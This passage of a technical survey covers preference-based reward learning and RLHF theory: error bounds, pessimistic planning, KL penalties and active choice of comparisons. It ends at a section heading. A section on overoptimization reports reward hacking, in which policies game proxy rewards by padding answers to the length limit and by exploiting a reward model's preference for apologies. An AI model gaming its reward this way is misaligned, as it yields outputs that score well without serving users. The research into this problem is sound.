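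Suppose the state yields A with probability x and B otherwise. The fitted value changes by only 1.8 per unit of x, but the error bound is still 4.5, so we can't tell from it which of two states is better. The information about the gap between A and B is 19.71, and the bound in expected features uses this to limit the error to 1.0.

### Why two optimal policies are different

The argument assumed the same policy under both rewards. If each reward has its own optimal policy, the difference between the two optimal values is no longer the value of u under a single policy, and its Lipschitz constant can be much larger than that of the reward error.

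A one-step example shows this. In state s, one action earns s and the other earns 0. The fitted reward of the first action is too low by 0.1 in every state, so neither action's reward error varies with the state, and the bound for a fixed policy would be zero. But the true optimal value is max(s, 0) and the fitted one is max(s − 0.1, 0). Between s = 0 and s = 0.1, the true value rises by 0.1 while the fitted value stays at zero, so the error changes by 1 per unit of distance. If the reward were too low by only 0.001, the error would change at the same rate between s = 0 and s = 0.001.

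Two weaker limits still hold. The earlier limit of 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the largest reward error, shrinks with more data but stays the same however close s and s′ are. Applying the standard bound to each reward separately gives a second limit, (L_true + L_fit)d(s, s′)/(1 − γL_P), where L_true and L_fit are the Lipschitz constants of the two rewards. This limit shrinks as the states get closer, but more data does not reduce it.

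A penalty for departing from a reference policy smooths the switch between actions. If the reference takes both actions equally often and β is the penalty coefficient, the optimal policy takes the first action with probability p = σ((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. The slope of the penalised value is the average of the slopes of r₁ and r₂, weighted by p and 1 − p. Because the sigmoid's slope is at most one quarter, an error of ε in r₁ − r₂ changes p by at most ε/(4β). In the example, with ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the error in the value changes by at most 0.025 per unit of distance, compared with 1 without the penalty.

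### Planning for win probability

The one-quarter bound on the sigmoid's slope also applies when a planner adds up the probabilities that people would choose each outcome over a fixed alternative, instead of adding up fitted rewards. If the fitted reward has Lipschitz constant L_r, the choice probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/4, so the bound on the value's sensitivity is also a quarter of the bound for fitted rewards.

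In the running example with B as the alternative, the win probabilities are 0.73 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.01 for C. State s1 is then better than s2 by 0.73 − (0.5 + 0.01)/2 = 0.475, with a standard error of 0.045. The relative error is 9%, compared with 17% for the fitted rewards. C now contributes about 1% of the variance, down from 83%.

Win probability is more precise because it barely depends on how bad C is. It puts C 0.49 below B, and the gap would be almost the same if C were much worse. Offered B for certain or a gamble with a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C, a planner that maximises win probability takes the gamble, which scores 0.55 against 0.5 for B. Under the fitted rewards, the gamble is worse than B by 0.40.

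*Preference learning made easy* (2025) treats win rate as the only grounded way to evaluate a model trained on preferences, and studies objectives that maximise an increasing function of the win probability. Standard RLHF belongs to this family, with log-odds as the function. The paper proves that if the Bradley-Terry model holds, all these objectives have the same solution, whichever alternative the answers are compared with. This is consistent with the example, because a language model can put all its probability on the best answer, whereas chance decides between A and C in the gamble. The choice of function also matters when there is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, because the policy then spreads its probability over several answers.

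When people disagree, maximising win probability can also lower average utility. An inequality in *Distortion of AI Alignment* bounds the loss. If each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the sigmoid multiplies utility gaps by 5, an option that wins at least half its comparisons against another has at least 39% of the other's average utility.

Some win rates can change faster than the one-quarter bound allows. In *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reward for an answer is the share of the reference model's answers that score lower, which developers can estimate from a fixed bank of answers. This share changes faster with the score when the reference scores are closer together. If they all lie within 0.1 of each other, an error of 0.1 in an answer's score could move it from the bottom of their range to the top.

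### UCB-BOLD

In some problems people's choices also affect what happens next. Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions*, study health apps that recommend at most one treatment a day, which the patient may or may not follow. The state x is the patient's capacity to engage, which the app is assumed to observe through daily questions. If the app recommends treatment i, the patient follows it with probability σ(x + μ_i), and the next state is

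x′ = ax + b_i + c_i·d + noise

Here d is 1 if the patient follows the recommendation and 0 otherwise, b_i is the effect of being asked, and c_i is the effect of following through. These are yes-or-no choices about a treatment, not pairwise comparisons, but x + μ_i plays the same role as a reward gap. The rewards themselves are known. Following a recommendation earns up to ρ̄, and low engagement costs up to β through a second sigmoid. (In this model, ρ̄ is not a confidence radius and β is not a drift penalty.)

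The expected reward is a sum of two sigmoids of x, so its Lipschitz constant is at most (β + ρ̄)/4. The quarter enters again through the transition, because a change in x also changes the chance that the patient follows the recommendation. Suppose a value function has Lipschitz constant L and never exceeds J̄ in size. If ā is the largest possible a, its expected value at the next state has a Lipschitz constant of at most āL + J̄/2. The term J̄/2 is one quarter of 2J̄, the most that following the recommendation could change the future value. Pulick and colleagues set J̄ = (β + ρ̄)/(1 − γ) and solve for the constant that value iteration preserves:

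L₁ = (β + ρ̄)/(4(1 − γā)) · (1 + 2γ/(1 − γ))

With β = ρ̄ = 1, γ = 0.9 and ā = 0.5, L₁ is about 17.3. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so values lie between −10 and 10 and differ by at most 20. For states more than 1.16 apart, the bound exceeds 20 and adds no information. The daily noise in the simulations has a standard deviation of about 1, so it can move a patient's state that far on an ordinary day.

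About 95% of L₁ comes from the transition term, in which one decision by the patient can change the future value by 40, twice the possible range. Using 20 instead would reduce L₁ to 9.1. A sharper bound uses the fact that following a recommendation moves the next state by at most some limit c̄, and so changes the future value by at most Lc̄. This gives the standard bound with L_P = ā + c̄/4. With c̄ = 1, the constant is 1.5, less than a tenth of L₁. The sharper bound requires γ(ā + c̄/4) to be below 1, which fails here once c̄ exceeds 2.4, whereas L₁ is always finite.

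The algorithm in the paper, UCB-BOLD, plans with estimated parameters and adds a bonus to the reward wherever those estimates are uncertain. For treatment i the bonus is

(ρ̄ + γL₁c̄)·κ·α_μ + γL₁·α_θ·E‖z‖_(V⁻¹)

The radius α_μ limits the error in μ_i, and κ limits the slope of the sigmoid, so the error in the probability of following is at most κ·α_μ. Each unit of that error changes the immediate reward by up to ρ̄ and later value by up to γL₁c̄. The radius α_θ limits the error in the effects a, b and c. The vector z contains the state, the recommendation and the patient's decision, and V is the regularised sum of zzᵀ over past days. Together, α_θ, z and V limit the error in the predicted next state, which is multiplied by L₁, the sensitivity of values to the state, to limit the error in value. Pulick and colleagues prove that planning with this bonus never underestimates the optimal value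 if the true parameters lie within the radii.

A loose L₁ makes the bonus larger, so the app tries uncertain treatments more often than it needs to. For example, if the effects are known exactly and c̄ = 1, κ = 1/4 and α_μ = 0.1, the bonus is 0.41 with L₁ and 0.06 with the sharper constant.

The radius for μ_i adapts the curvature-based result of Faury and colleagues, and its constants are large too. With three treatments, 95% confidence and μ_i known to lie between −1 and 1, α_μ falls below 2 only after about 15,000 recommendations of that treatment, or roughly 41 years of daily use. Until then, the radius excludes no possible value of μ_i, because two numbers between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2. These figures assume a nearly optimal choice of regularisation and the steepest possible slope.

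The bonus also varies with the state, which makes the optimistic value function more sensitive to the state than the true one. Its Lipschitz constant L₂ contains both radii, so it grows with uncertainty. With the same rewards and discount, engagement between −5 and 5, and a regulariser of 1, each unit of α_θ adds about 700 to L₂. The version of α_θ in L₂ also grows slowly with the length of treatment. L₂ appears only in the analysis, so its size doesn't affect the app's decisions.

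Bounds this loose can establish how fast regret grows. Regret here is the sum over days of the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy in use. Pulick and colleagues prove that it grows roughly as the square root of the number of days, so the average gap goes to zero. Any finite L₁ and L₂ would give this rate. L₁ also gives a useful bound for states that are very close together. UCB-BOLD computes values on a grid, and with a spacing of 0.01, the optimal value at any state differs from its value at the nearest grid point by at most 0.09. But to decide whether one state is enough better than another to justify a particular cost, a planner needs the value difference itself and its standard error.

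The simulations are better evidence of how the algorithm performs. Pulick and colleagues fitted the model to data from 16 people who received prompts at work to stand up or move, then generated 100 synthetic patients and simulated 730 days for each. They scaled regret so that random recommendations score about 1. Among the worst-served 5% of patients, UCB-BOLD averaged 0.30, the next best algorithm 0.66, and a version that learned but didn't plan ahead 0.87. Under some conditions, though, simple rules were good enough for up to half the patients. The synthetic patients follow the model exactly, so these results show the benefit of planning when the model is right. The researchers did not use the trial data to test the model against alternatives.

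### When the state itself is uncertain

So far the planner has known which state it is in. If it doesn't, the sensitivity of the value determines how much a mistake costs. In the example where x halves at each step and the reward is x, being wrong about the current state by 0.1 changes the value by 0.18. Being wrong about every transition is more costly. Asadi and colleagues show that, if a learned model's next-state distributions are within Δ of the true ones, the error in value is at most

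γL_rΔ/((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

where K is the smaller of the true and learned transition constants. They state this for K below 1/2, but the proof works whenever γK is below 1. With Δ = 0.1 and K = 0.5, the bound is 1.6, nine times the cost of the single mistake. In their experiments with two simulated control tasks, policies did best when the researchers limited the learned model's Lipschitz constant to an intermediate value.

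Sometimes the state is hidden and the planner has only a belief, a probability for each possible state. Meshram, Krishna and Kaza (2026), in *Whittle Index Policy for Three State Collapsing Bandits*, consider a planner that looks after many patients or machines and sees the state of one only when it acts on it. They prove that the optimal value for each patient or machine has a Lipschitz constant of L_R/(1 − γc) in the belief, where L_R is half the largest range of rewards for an action and the distance between beliefs is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The factor c measures how much of a difference between beliefs can survive one step. Since c is at most 1, the bound is finite. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the bound is 0.91.

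Their result depends on seeing the state either completely or not at all. When the evidence is partial, updating a belief by Bayes' rule can enlarge an existing error in it. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study how this affects reward learning. In their setting, people compare trajectories, and the analyst infers the hidden states using a learned model of the transitions and observations. The features of a trajectory are averages under these inferred beliefs. People's choices follow the features computed from the correct beliefs, but the reward is fitted using features computed from the inaccurate beliefs.

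Zolnouri and Cayci first bound the belief error. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two hidden states, and κ_Φ the smallest overlap between their observation distributions. If α = (1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) is below 1, the expected belief error is at most 1/(1 − α) times the error that model mistakes add at each step. This requirement is strong because, if the observation distributions overlap by half, the next-state distributions must overlap by more than 60%, which rules out hidden states that usually persist.

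Errors in the inferred beliefs distort the features, and more comparisons can't remove the distortion. Suppose one trajectory certainly ended in A and the other in B, but the inferred beliefs give A a probability of 90% for the first and 10% for the second. The computed feature difference is then 0.8 instead of 1. With unlimited comparisons, the fit matches the 73% of choices that favour A, so 0.8θ = 0.995 and θ = 1.24, which is 25% higher than the 0.995 that the correct difference would give. A planner given the true outcomes would therefore overvalue A relative to B by 25%, but if the planner's beliefs are blurred in the same way as the inferred ones, the two errors cancel.

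The general bound has a statistical term proportional to 1/√n, a term for the belief error ε_b, and a term for the regularisation λ. Part of its proof uses the one-quarter bound to limit how much wrong features change the predicted choices. Zolnouri and Cayci set λ roughly proportional to ε_b, so the last two terms shrink only as √ε_b. Halving them requires reducing ε_b to a quarter of its value, regardless of the number of comparisons.

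Zolnouri and Cayci separately simulated the belief errors, the fitting of the transition and observation model, and reward learning. The reward-learning simulation had 20 hidden states, five reward weights and trajectories of ten steps. They generated choices from the correct features, then fitted the rewards using features with a set belief error between 0.05 and 0.30 and between 10 and 50,000 comparisons. Over 100 trials at each setting, the median error fell as comparisons increased, was generally larger when the beliefs were worse, and always stayed below the bound.

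It means little here that the error stays below the bound. At ε_b = 0.05 and with unlimited comparisons, the bound is 8.0, but the limits on features and weights already keep the error below 4.0. The measure of error also includes λ, so it partly builds in the effect of worse beliefs. Raising ε_b from 0.05 to 0.30 multiplies √λ by 2.7, so the measured error could rise even if the fitted weights were equally accurate. When the researchers used ordinary distance between weight vectors instead, they found the same broad pattern, but the curves for different belief errors sometimes crossed.

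A corollary bounds the error in a fixed policy's values by the radius times B_r/((1 − γ)√λ), where B_r is the largest length of a feature vector. At γ = 0.9 and ε_b = 0.05, the settings of the reward-learning simulation give a bound of 8.5 even with unlimited comparisons. The limits on features and weights alone already keep the error below 1.8. The corollary compares the two rewards at the same belief. Starting from the wrong belief adds an error of at most the value's Lipschitz constant times the distance between the planner's belief and the correct one. With the constant of 0.91 from the example above, assigning a state 90% probability when the correct probability is 100% adds at most 0.18.

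## Choosing a policy from a fixed set of comparisons

A planner that searches many options for the highest fitted reward tends to pick one whose reward the fit has overestimated. Suppose one option has a true reward of 0.5, which the data determine exactly. Another 100 options have a true reward of 0, and their fitted rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.225, the standard error of the gap between A and B in the running example. Each of the 100 has only a 1.3% chance of looking better than the good option, but there is a 73% chance that at least one of them does. The planner then picks a worse option and loses 0.5, more than twice the standard deviation of the errors.

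### Scoring each policy by its worst plausible reward

Zhu and colleagues counter this with pessimism, judging each policy by the lowest value it could have, given the data. For a one-step choice, their algorithm needs the fitted weights θ̂, the regularised covariance Σ, the confidence radius ρ, the distribution of states and a reference vector v that the analyst chooses.

The algorithm begins by building the confidence set, which contains every allowed weight vector within ρ of θ̂. It then scores each policy by its worst reward in that set. If φ(π) is the average feature vector of the options that policy π picks, the score is

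Ĵ(π) = min θ·(φ(π) − v) = θ̂·(φ(π) − v) − ρ‖φ(π) − v‖_(Σ⁻¹)

The minimum runs over the confidence set, and the second form follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If the limit on the weights cuts off part of the ellipsoid, the second form is more conservative than necessary. The algorithm returns the policy π̂ with the highest score.

To bound the loss, let J(π) be the true value of a policy minus θ*·v. Then

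J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last is at most zero whenever the set contains the true weights, since a worst case can't exceed the truth. In the first bracket, the true weights and the worst weights are each within ρ of the fit, so

loss ≤ 2ρ‖φ(π*) − v‖_(Σ⁻¹)

This is Theorem 3.2, which includes the 2 in an unspecified constant. The theorem holds with the same probability as Lemma 3.1, which gives the radius.

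The length on the right is the coverage term, and it involves only the best policy. The corresponding bound for the plain fit contains φ(π*) − φ(π̂), where π̂ is the policy the search returns, so the data must cover every policy the search might pick. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) calls these two requirements single-policy and all-policy coverage. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of π*, so even if the comparisons cover the best policy poorly, the pessimistic planner still does nearly as well as any policy they cover well.

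### What the reference vector does

The two-action example from Zhu and colleagues, with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), shows why v matters. With v = 0, the coverage term for the first action is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)), where λ is the regularisation. This term is about 10 at λ = 0.01 and grows without limit as λ goes to zero, because the data contain no information about the first weight. With v = (1, 0), the term is 1/√(1 + λ), which never exceeds 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

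Subtracting v shifts the fitted value of every policy equally, so it doesn't affect a planner that uses the plain fit. It can change the pessimistic choice, because the deduction for uncertainty depends on the distance from v. Suppose that reaching s1 in the running example carries a penalty 3 units larger than reaching s2, which leaves s1 ahead by 0.29. With the Fisher information as Σ and a radius of 2.45, the uncertainty in this difference is 1.35. If v is the feature vector of s2, then s2 scores 0 and s1 scores −1.06, so the planner picks s2. If v is the feature vector of s1, then s1 scores 0 and s2 scores −1.64, so it picks s1. The reference vector therefore acts as a default, and the planner chooses something else only when its estimated advantage over v exceeds the uncertainty.

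### A case where the plain fit never recovers

Theorem 3.9 uses a problem with one state and four actions. The true weights are −1 and 0.1, plus a third weight of 0.9 that makes them sum to zero but multiplies no feature. People compare a1 with a2 in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a2 with a3 in the other one.

| Action | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if a2 beats a3 | Length in Σ⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
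| a1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | about 1.5 | about √n |
| a2 | (1, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 | √n |
| a3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | about 0.1 | about 1 |

The comparisons of a1 with a2 determine only the second weight, so the first weight depends on the single choice between a2 and a3. The person picks a2 with probability σ(−1), or 27%. If they do, a larger first weight always makes the data more probable, and the fit raises it until the limit on the weights stops it at about 1.4. Under the fitted weights, a1 looks better than a4, and a2 better than a3, by exactly the first weight, so the planner picks a1 or a2 and loses at least 1.

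The expected loss is therefore about 0.27, however large n is. Zhu and colleagues state a lower bound of 0.1 for every n above 1. Their proof assumes n > 500 to control the second weight, but that weight doesn't affect the argument above. In small data sets the limit on the weights can hold the first weight below zero, but in at most about 2% of cases. The error of about 2.4 in the first weight doesn't show in the average fit, because it affects only one comparison and, at n = 500, contributes just 0.11 to the root-mean-square error in the compared gaps.

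With v = 0, the pessimistic planner's default is a3, which scores 0. If the confidence set contains the true weights, a1 and a2 can't score above their true rewards of −0.9 and −1, so the planner picks a3 or a4 and loses at most 0.1. Because the length for a4 stays close to 1, Theorem 3.2 bounds the loss by a constant times 1/√n.

That constant is large. With the explicit radius from "The confidence radius of a fitted preference model", ρ is about 13/√n, so the planner typically needs about 17,000 comparisons before it chooses a4 over a3. Zhu and colleagues simulated this problem with 10 to 500 comparisons, 100 times at each size. The plain fit kept producing bad policies, while the pessimistic policy's loss fell towards zero. They presumably used a much smaller radius than the one the proof guarantees.

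The plain fit fails here because the decisive pair gets one comparison no matter how much data people provide. If that pair made up a fixed share of the data, the fit would eventually recover. The example matters most when new data mostly repeat familiar cases and the planner can still choose unfamiliar ones.

### The lower bound and longer tasks

Theorem 3.10 shows that no method can do much better than pessimism in general. If the coverage term is at most Λ and n is large enough, there are problems with d weights on which every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). The construction has d/3 states with three actions each, and the comparisons rarely include one of the two actions that might be best. The upper bound depends on Λ, d and n in the same way, but it also contains the inverse slope 1/m, which is absent from the lower bound because the rewards in the construction are small.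 The bounds therefore match only when the range of rewards is fixed.

Theorem 5.2 covers comparisons of whole trajectories in tasks with several steps. The algorithm replaces φ(π) with the expected total features under π, and computing these requires knowing the transition probabilities. Planning also becomes harder. The deduction is the length of a summed vector and can't be divided into separate rewards for each step, so value iteration no longer applies directly.

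Pessimism is even harder when people compare single actions by their long-run value. These comparisons bound the error in the estimate of Q*, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally. Scoring a policy pessimistically requires a lower bound on the value of taking an action and then following *that policy*, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to get one.

### The reference-model penalty as a substitute

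The confidence set is impractical to compute for a large neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from a reference model can take its place, because it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Taking logarithms in the formula for the best penalised policy gives

ln(π(y)/π(y′)) = ln(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β

An error of e in the reward gap therefore changes the policy's log-odds by e/β. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same factor to trace how a temporary shift in raters' judgement reaches the tuned model. In the running example, an error of one standard error in the gap between A and B multiplies the odds by 1.25 at β = 1 and by 9.5 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the lower end of the usual range according to Kim and colleagues, it multiplies them by about 6 billion.

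A larger β limits the damage from errors but also limits what the policy can gain. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* treats this reduction in gain as a separate term in the loss. The term is at most β times the divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference. If the reference gives the best answer a probability of one in a million, the term can reach 1.4 at β = 0.1.

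In a task with several steps, the penalty also limits how far the policy can move towards events that the reference rarely produces. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, proves such a limit for rewards between 0 and 1. With H = 1/(1 − γ), an event that has probability p under the best penalised policy has at least probability

e^(−2.75H/β) · p^(1 + 6H/β)

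under the reference. At β = 6H, an event with a probability of 10% under the policy has at least 0.6% under the reference. At β = H, the guaranteed minimum is only about six in a billion.

The penalty depends on how probable an answer is under the reference, not on how many comparisons inform its reward. In the four-action problem, suppose the reference takes all four actions equally often and the person has picked a2 over a3. At β = 1, the penalised policy takes a1 or a2 80% of the time. At β = 10, it still does so 53% of the time, and it stays so close to the reference that it loses more than 0.5 even when the person picks a3.

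Huang, Zhan and colleagues argue that the usual penalty is too weak even when it measures distance from the data.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) replaces the KL penalty with one based on a coverage measure C, the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's own answers. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the policy's average reward error is at most √C times the root-mean-square error over the reference model's answers.

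Suppose the policy raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%. This adds 0.01 · ln(10,000), or about 0.09, to the Kullback-Leibler divergence, but 0.01 · 10,000 = 100 to C. If the fitted reward of that answer is too high by 10 and all others are exact, the root-mean-square error over answers drawn from the reference is 0.01, yet the fitted reward overstates the policy's value by 0.1. At β = 0.1, the usual penalty for this change is about 0.009, which is less than the false gain, while the new penalty is about 10.

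The new penalty also places a tighter limit on large increases in an answer's probability. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the usual penalty allows the probability to grow by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while the combined penalty that Huang and colleagues use allows a factor of order 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these are about 22,000 and 11. In direct preference optimisation, the change takes one line of code, which replaces ln z with z + ln z, where z is the probability ratio. The resulting guarantee requires only single-policy coverage, but its error bound still grows as e^(2R). The best β also depends on the coverage of a policy that the analyst doesn't know.

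Pessimism can also help when combined with the usual penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reviews results in which the number of samples needed for a loss of ε grows as 1/ε. The plain fit achieves this only if the data cover all policies, or with a bound that grows exponentially in 1/β, like that of Wu and colleagues. Adding pessimism removes the exponential dependence and requires only single-policy coverage.

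Liu gives an example where the penalty alone fails, using observed rewards instead of comparisons. The reference takes one action half the time, and that action succeeds with probability 3/4, where success means a permanent reward of 1 per step. The other half of the time, it takes one of many rare actions, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2 and typically appears in the data at most once. If a rare action succeeds in its only trial, the plain fit treats it as certain to succeed. With γ = 0.9, 20,000 recorded steps, 2,000 rare actions and β up to about 0.26, the expected loss is at least 0.81, compared with a best value of about 6.7. The pessimistic method's loss goes to zero with more data.

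This failure occurs only when β is small and the number of rare actions grows with the data. In a separate simulation with a large β, the plain fit lost less than either pessimistic version. Liu leaves open whether pessimism is necessary in that case.

### Overoptimization

During training, the policy moves towards answers with high fitted reward, and the reward model may have little data on those answers. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people, so that they could measure the true reward throughout training. The fitted reward kept rising, but the true reward rose and then fell, a pattern researchers call overoptimization.

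*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a case in legal reasoning where the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward evaluations while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. Answers grew by 87 words on average and clustered at the length limit. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model learned to score apologies highly, and the policy exploited this.

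These failures can occur even when error on the original data is low. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains, the error that matters to a penalised policy is an average over the reference model's answers, weighted by exp(reward/β). A few answers with high rewards can dominate this average while hardly affecting the unweighted one.

### Refitting the reward with importance weights

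In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) try to correct the reward model without collecting new labels. They assume the reward model can't represent the true reward exactly. Even with unlimited data, it then converges to the reward that best predicts choices between the initial model's answers, but a different reward would best predict choices between the current policy's answers.

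Their correction multiplies the loss on each comparison of answers a and b by an importance weight

w = π(a)π(b)/(π₁(a)π₁(b))

where π is the current policy and π₁ the initial model. The probability of the person's choice is the same under both models, so it cancels. If the current policy produces each answer ten times as often as the initial model did, the comparison counts 100 times as much. The weighted fit is consistent for the current policy, but its error bound is proportional to the largest weight, so a few comparisons can dominate when the policy has moved far.

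In a small demonstration, the action was a point in a plane and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. Standard training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Refitting with the full weights produced a nearly optimal policy in three rounds.

For language models, Ackermann and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter gold model to label the comparisons and judge the results. They trained a policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, refitted the reward model, and repeated this for up to three rounds. On a summarisation task, a one-billion-parameter model beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three rounds, averaged over three runs. With a 6.9-billion-parameter model and a related algorithm, the win rate rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were about three percentage points. When GPT-4.1 nano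 replaced the gold model as labeller and judge, the win rate on summarisation rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The evidence that the importance weights caused these gains is weaker. To limit the weights' variance, the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. After each round they also measured the drift penalty from the latest policy instead of the initial one. In a single-run ablation, ordinary PPO won 59.6% of the time, and moving the penalty's reference without refitting the reward raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. Moving the reference accounts for about two thirds of the improvement after three rounds. The ablation did not include a refit with equal weights, so it cannot separate the effect of the weights from the effect of refitting. Weakening the penalty in ordinary PPO also helped,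 but less than the full method did.

### Constraining the reward model during training

*Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (Jia, 2026) uses a confidence set to train language models. The set contains every reward whose log-likelihood is within a chosen distance of the maximum, and it replaces the ellipsoid. In the running example, the interval of 3.1 to 7.5 for the gap between B and C is such a set, with a distance of 1.92. The algorithm then picks the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over a reference policy, whose value plays the role of the reference vector v.

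A practical version replaces the strict limit with a trade-off. It trains the reward model to give the current policy as small a lead over the reference as possible while still assigning high probability to the recorded choices, and it trains the policy against that reward model. The method gathers new comparisons in every round, so its results don't isolate the benefit of pessimism on a fixed data set. Its theoretical bound on cumulative loss is proportional to 1/m, while the matching lower bound lacks this factor.

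Jia tested the method on two 7-billion-parameter models, with GPT-4 choosing between answers in 300 rounds of 32 comparisons. For LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks reached 57.1% to 57.6%, depending on the type of reward model. PPO reached 49.9% and direct preference optimisation 50.8% when these also gathered new comparisons. For Qwen2-7B, the method reached 71.8% to 72.4%, compared with 67.6% for PPO and 67.2% for direct preference optimisation. Fitting the reward model in the ordinary way before each policy update gave significantly worse results, which suggests that the worst-case training contributed to the gain. Benchmark accuracy measures overoptimization only indirectly, because it doesn't track the gap between fitted and true reward as the policy changes.

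## Collecting comparisons when rewards are far apart

Pessimism is a way to plan with a fixed set of comparisons. If people can still make more, the analyst can choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the rewards the plan depends on.

The effect of one more comparison follows from the total curvature H of the log-likelihood. Let z be the feature difference of the new pair and s the sigmoid's slope at its gap. The comparison adds s·zzᵀ to H, so the variance of a value difference with feature vector v falls by

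s(vᵀH⁻¹z)² / (1 + s·zᵀH⁻¹z)

A comparison helps most when its outcome is hard to predict and its options differ in a direction that is still uncertain and matters to the plan. In the running example, the variance of the value difference between s1 and s2 is 0.303, and the analyst can choose from three comparisons to collect next.

| Next comparison | Slope s | Standard error of the gap | Fall in variance |
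|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 0.197 | 0.225 | 0.0005 |
| B with C | 0.0099 | 1.005 | 0.0025 |
| A with C | 0.0037 | 1.030 | 0.0011 |

Comparing B with C is the best choice, even though the outcome is nearly certain. But choosing well among these pairs helps only a little. The best split of the original 200 comparisons, 62 of A with B and 138 of B with C, would have reduced the standard error from 0.55 to 0.51.

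### Rules for choosing the next pair

The simplest rule is to compare the pair whose feature difference the data cover least. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, 2024) search all prompts and pairs of answers for the largest ‖z‖_(H⁻¹), ask a person to compare that pair, refit and repeat. They bound the planner's loss at the worst prompt after T comparisons by a term of order d√(κ/T), leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the weight limit. Here κ is the largest inverse slope, 1/m. They believe the factor √κ is unavoidable because the planner needs rewards, not just choice probabilities.

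Das and colleagues also show how random selection can fail. Suppose each of N prompts has two answers, and the first answer's reward is always higher by ln(N − 1). The feature difference is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, where it is (−1/2, √3/2). With T comparisons at random prompts, the probability that people never see the odd prompt and always choose the better answer is at least 1 − 2T/N. The fit then puts all the weight on the first feature and predicts the wrong answer for the odd prompt. With 1,000 prompts and 50 comparisons, this happens at least 90% of the time, and the reward on that prompt is 6.9 units lower than it could be. The active rule would reach the odd prompt by its second comparison. However, the example depends on judging the planner by its worst prompt, since the average loss over all 1,000 is only 0.007.

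In experiments with GPT-2 and film reviews, a reward model trained on 5% of the comparisons, chosen actively, was more accurate than one trained on 40% chosen at random. A sentiment classifier made the choices instead of people. In a second test on dialogues, the policy trained with active selection beat the one trained with random selection 60% of the time. For speed, the practical version of the algorithm measures uncertainty with the plain covariance, which leaves out the slopes, so its advantage came from covering more varied feature differences rather than from seeking out close decisions.

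Even the theoretical rule ignores the sigmoid's slope at the comparison it requests. In the running example it would choose A with C, which has the largest standard error but reduces the variance less than half as much as B with C. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) scores comparisons by Fisher information, which favours both varied features and nontrivial outcomes. One such score, the determinant of the information matrix, rises with s·zᵀH⁻¹z, which is 0.01 for A with B and for B with C, and 0.004 for A with C. This score therefore ranks A with C last, but it does not account for the plan depending more on C than on A.

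Other methods are designed only to learn which option is better. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, point out that a wide confidence interval is harmless for this purpose if it lies entirely above zero. Their ideal design minimises the largest ratio of a gap's uncertainty to its size. In the running example, the ratio is 0.23 for A and B and 0.22 for B and C, so by this measure the two gaps are about equally well known. However, the gap between B and C contributes 83% of the variance of the value difference.

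*Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) studies how to choose comparisons for prompt routing, which means sending each prompt to whichever of several language models is likely to answer it best. After an initial phase of random comparisons, the algorithm estimates the probability p that one model beats another on the current prompt, and selects pairs in proportion to p(1 − p). Under the Bradley-Terry model, this is the slope of the sigmoid at the pair's reward gap. The method works with many kinds of estimator, and its regret falls as 1/√T, which matches a lower bound. The guarantee requires all the true probabilities to stay at least δ away from 0 and 1. With δ = 0.01, a Bradley-Terry gap can't exceed 4.6.

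In the running example, this rule would assign 94% of comparisons to A with B, 5% to B with C and 2% to A with C. That suits someone who wants to know which option is best, but it works very badly for estimating the value difference. In 200 comparisons, there is a 90% chance that C never wins, and then the gap between B and C has no finite estimate. The rule also gives full weight to a pair of equally bad models, even though neither will ever receive a prompt.

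### The cost of a weak opponent

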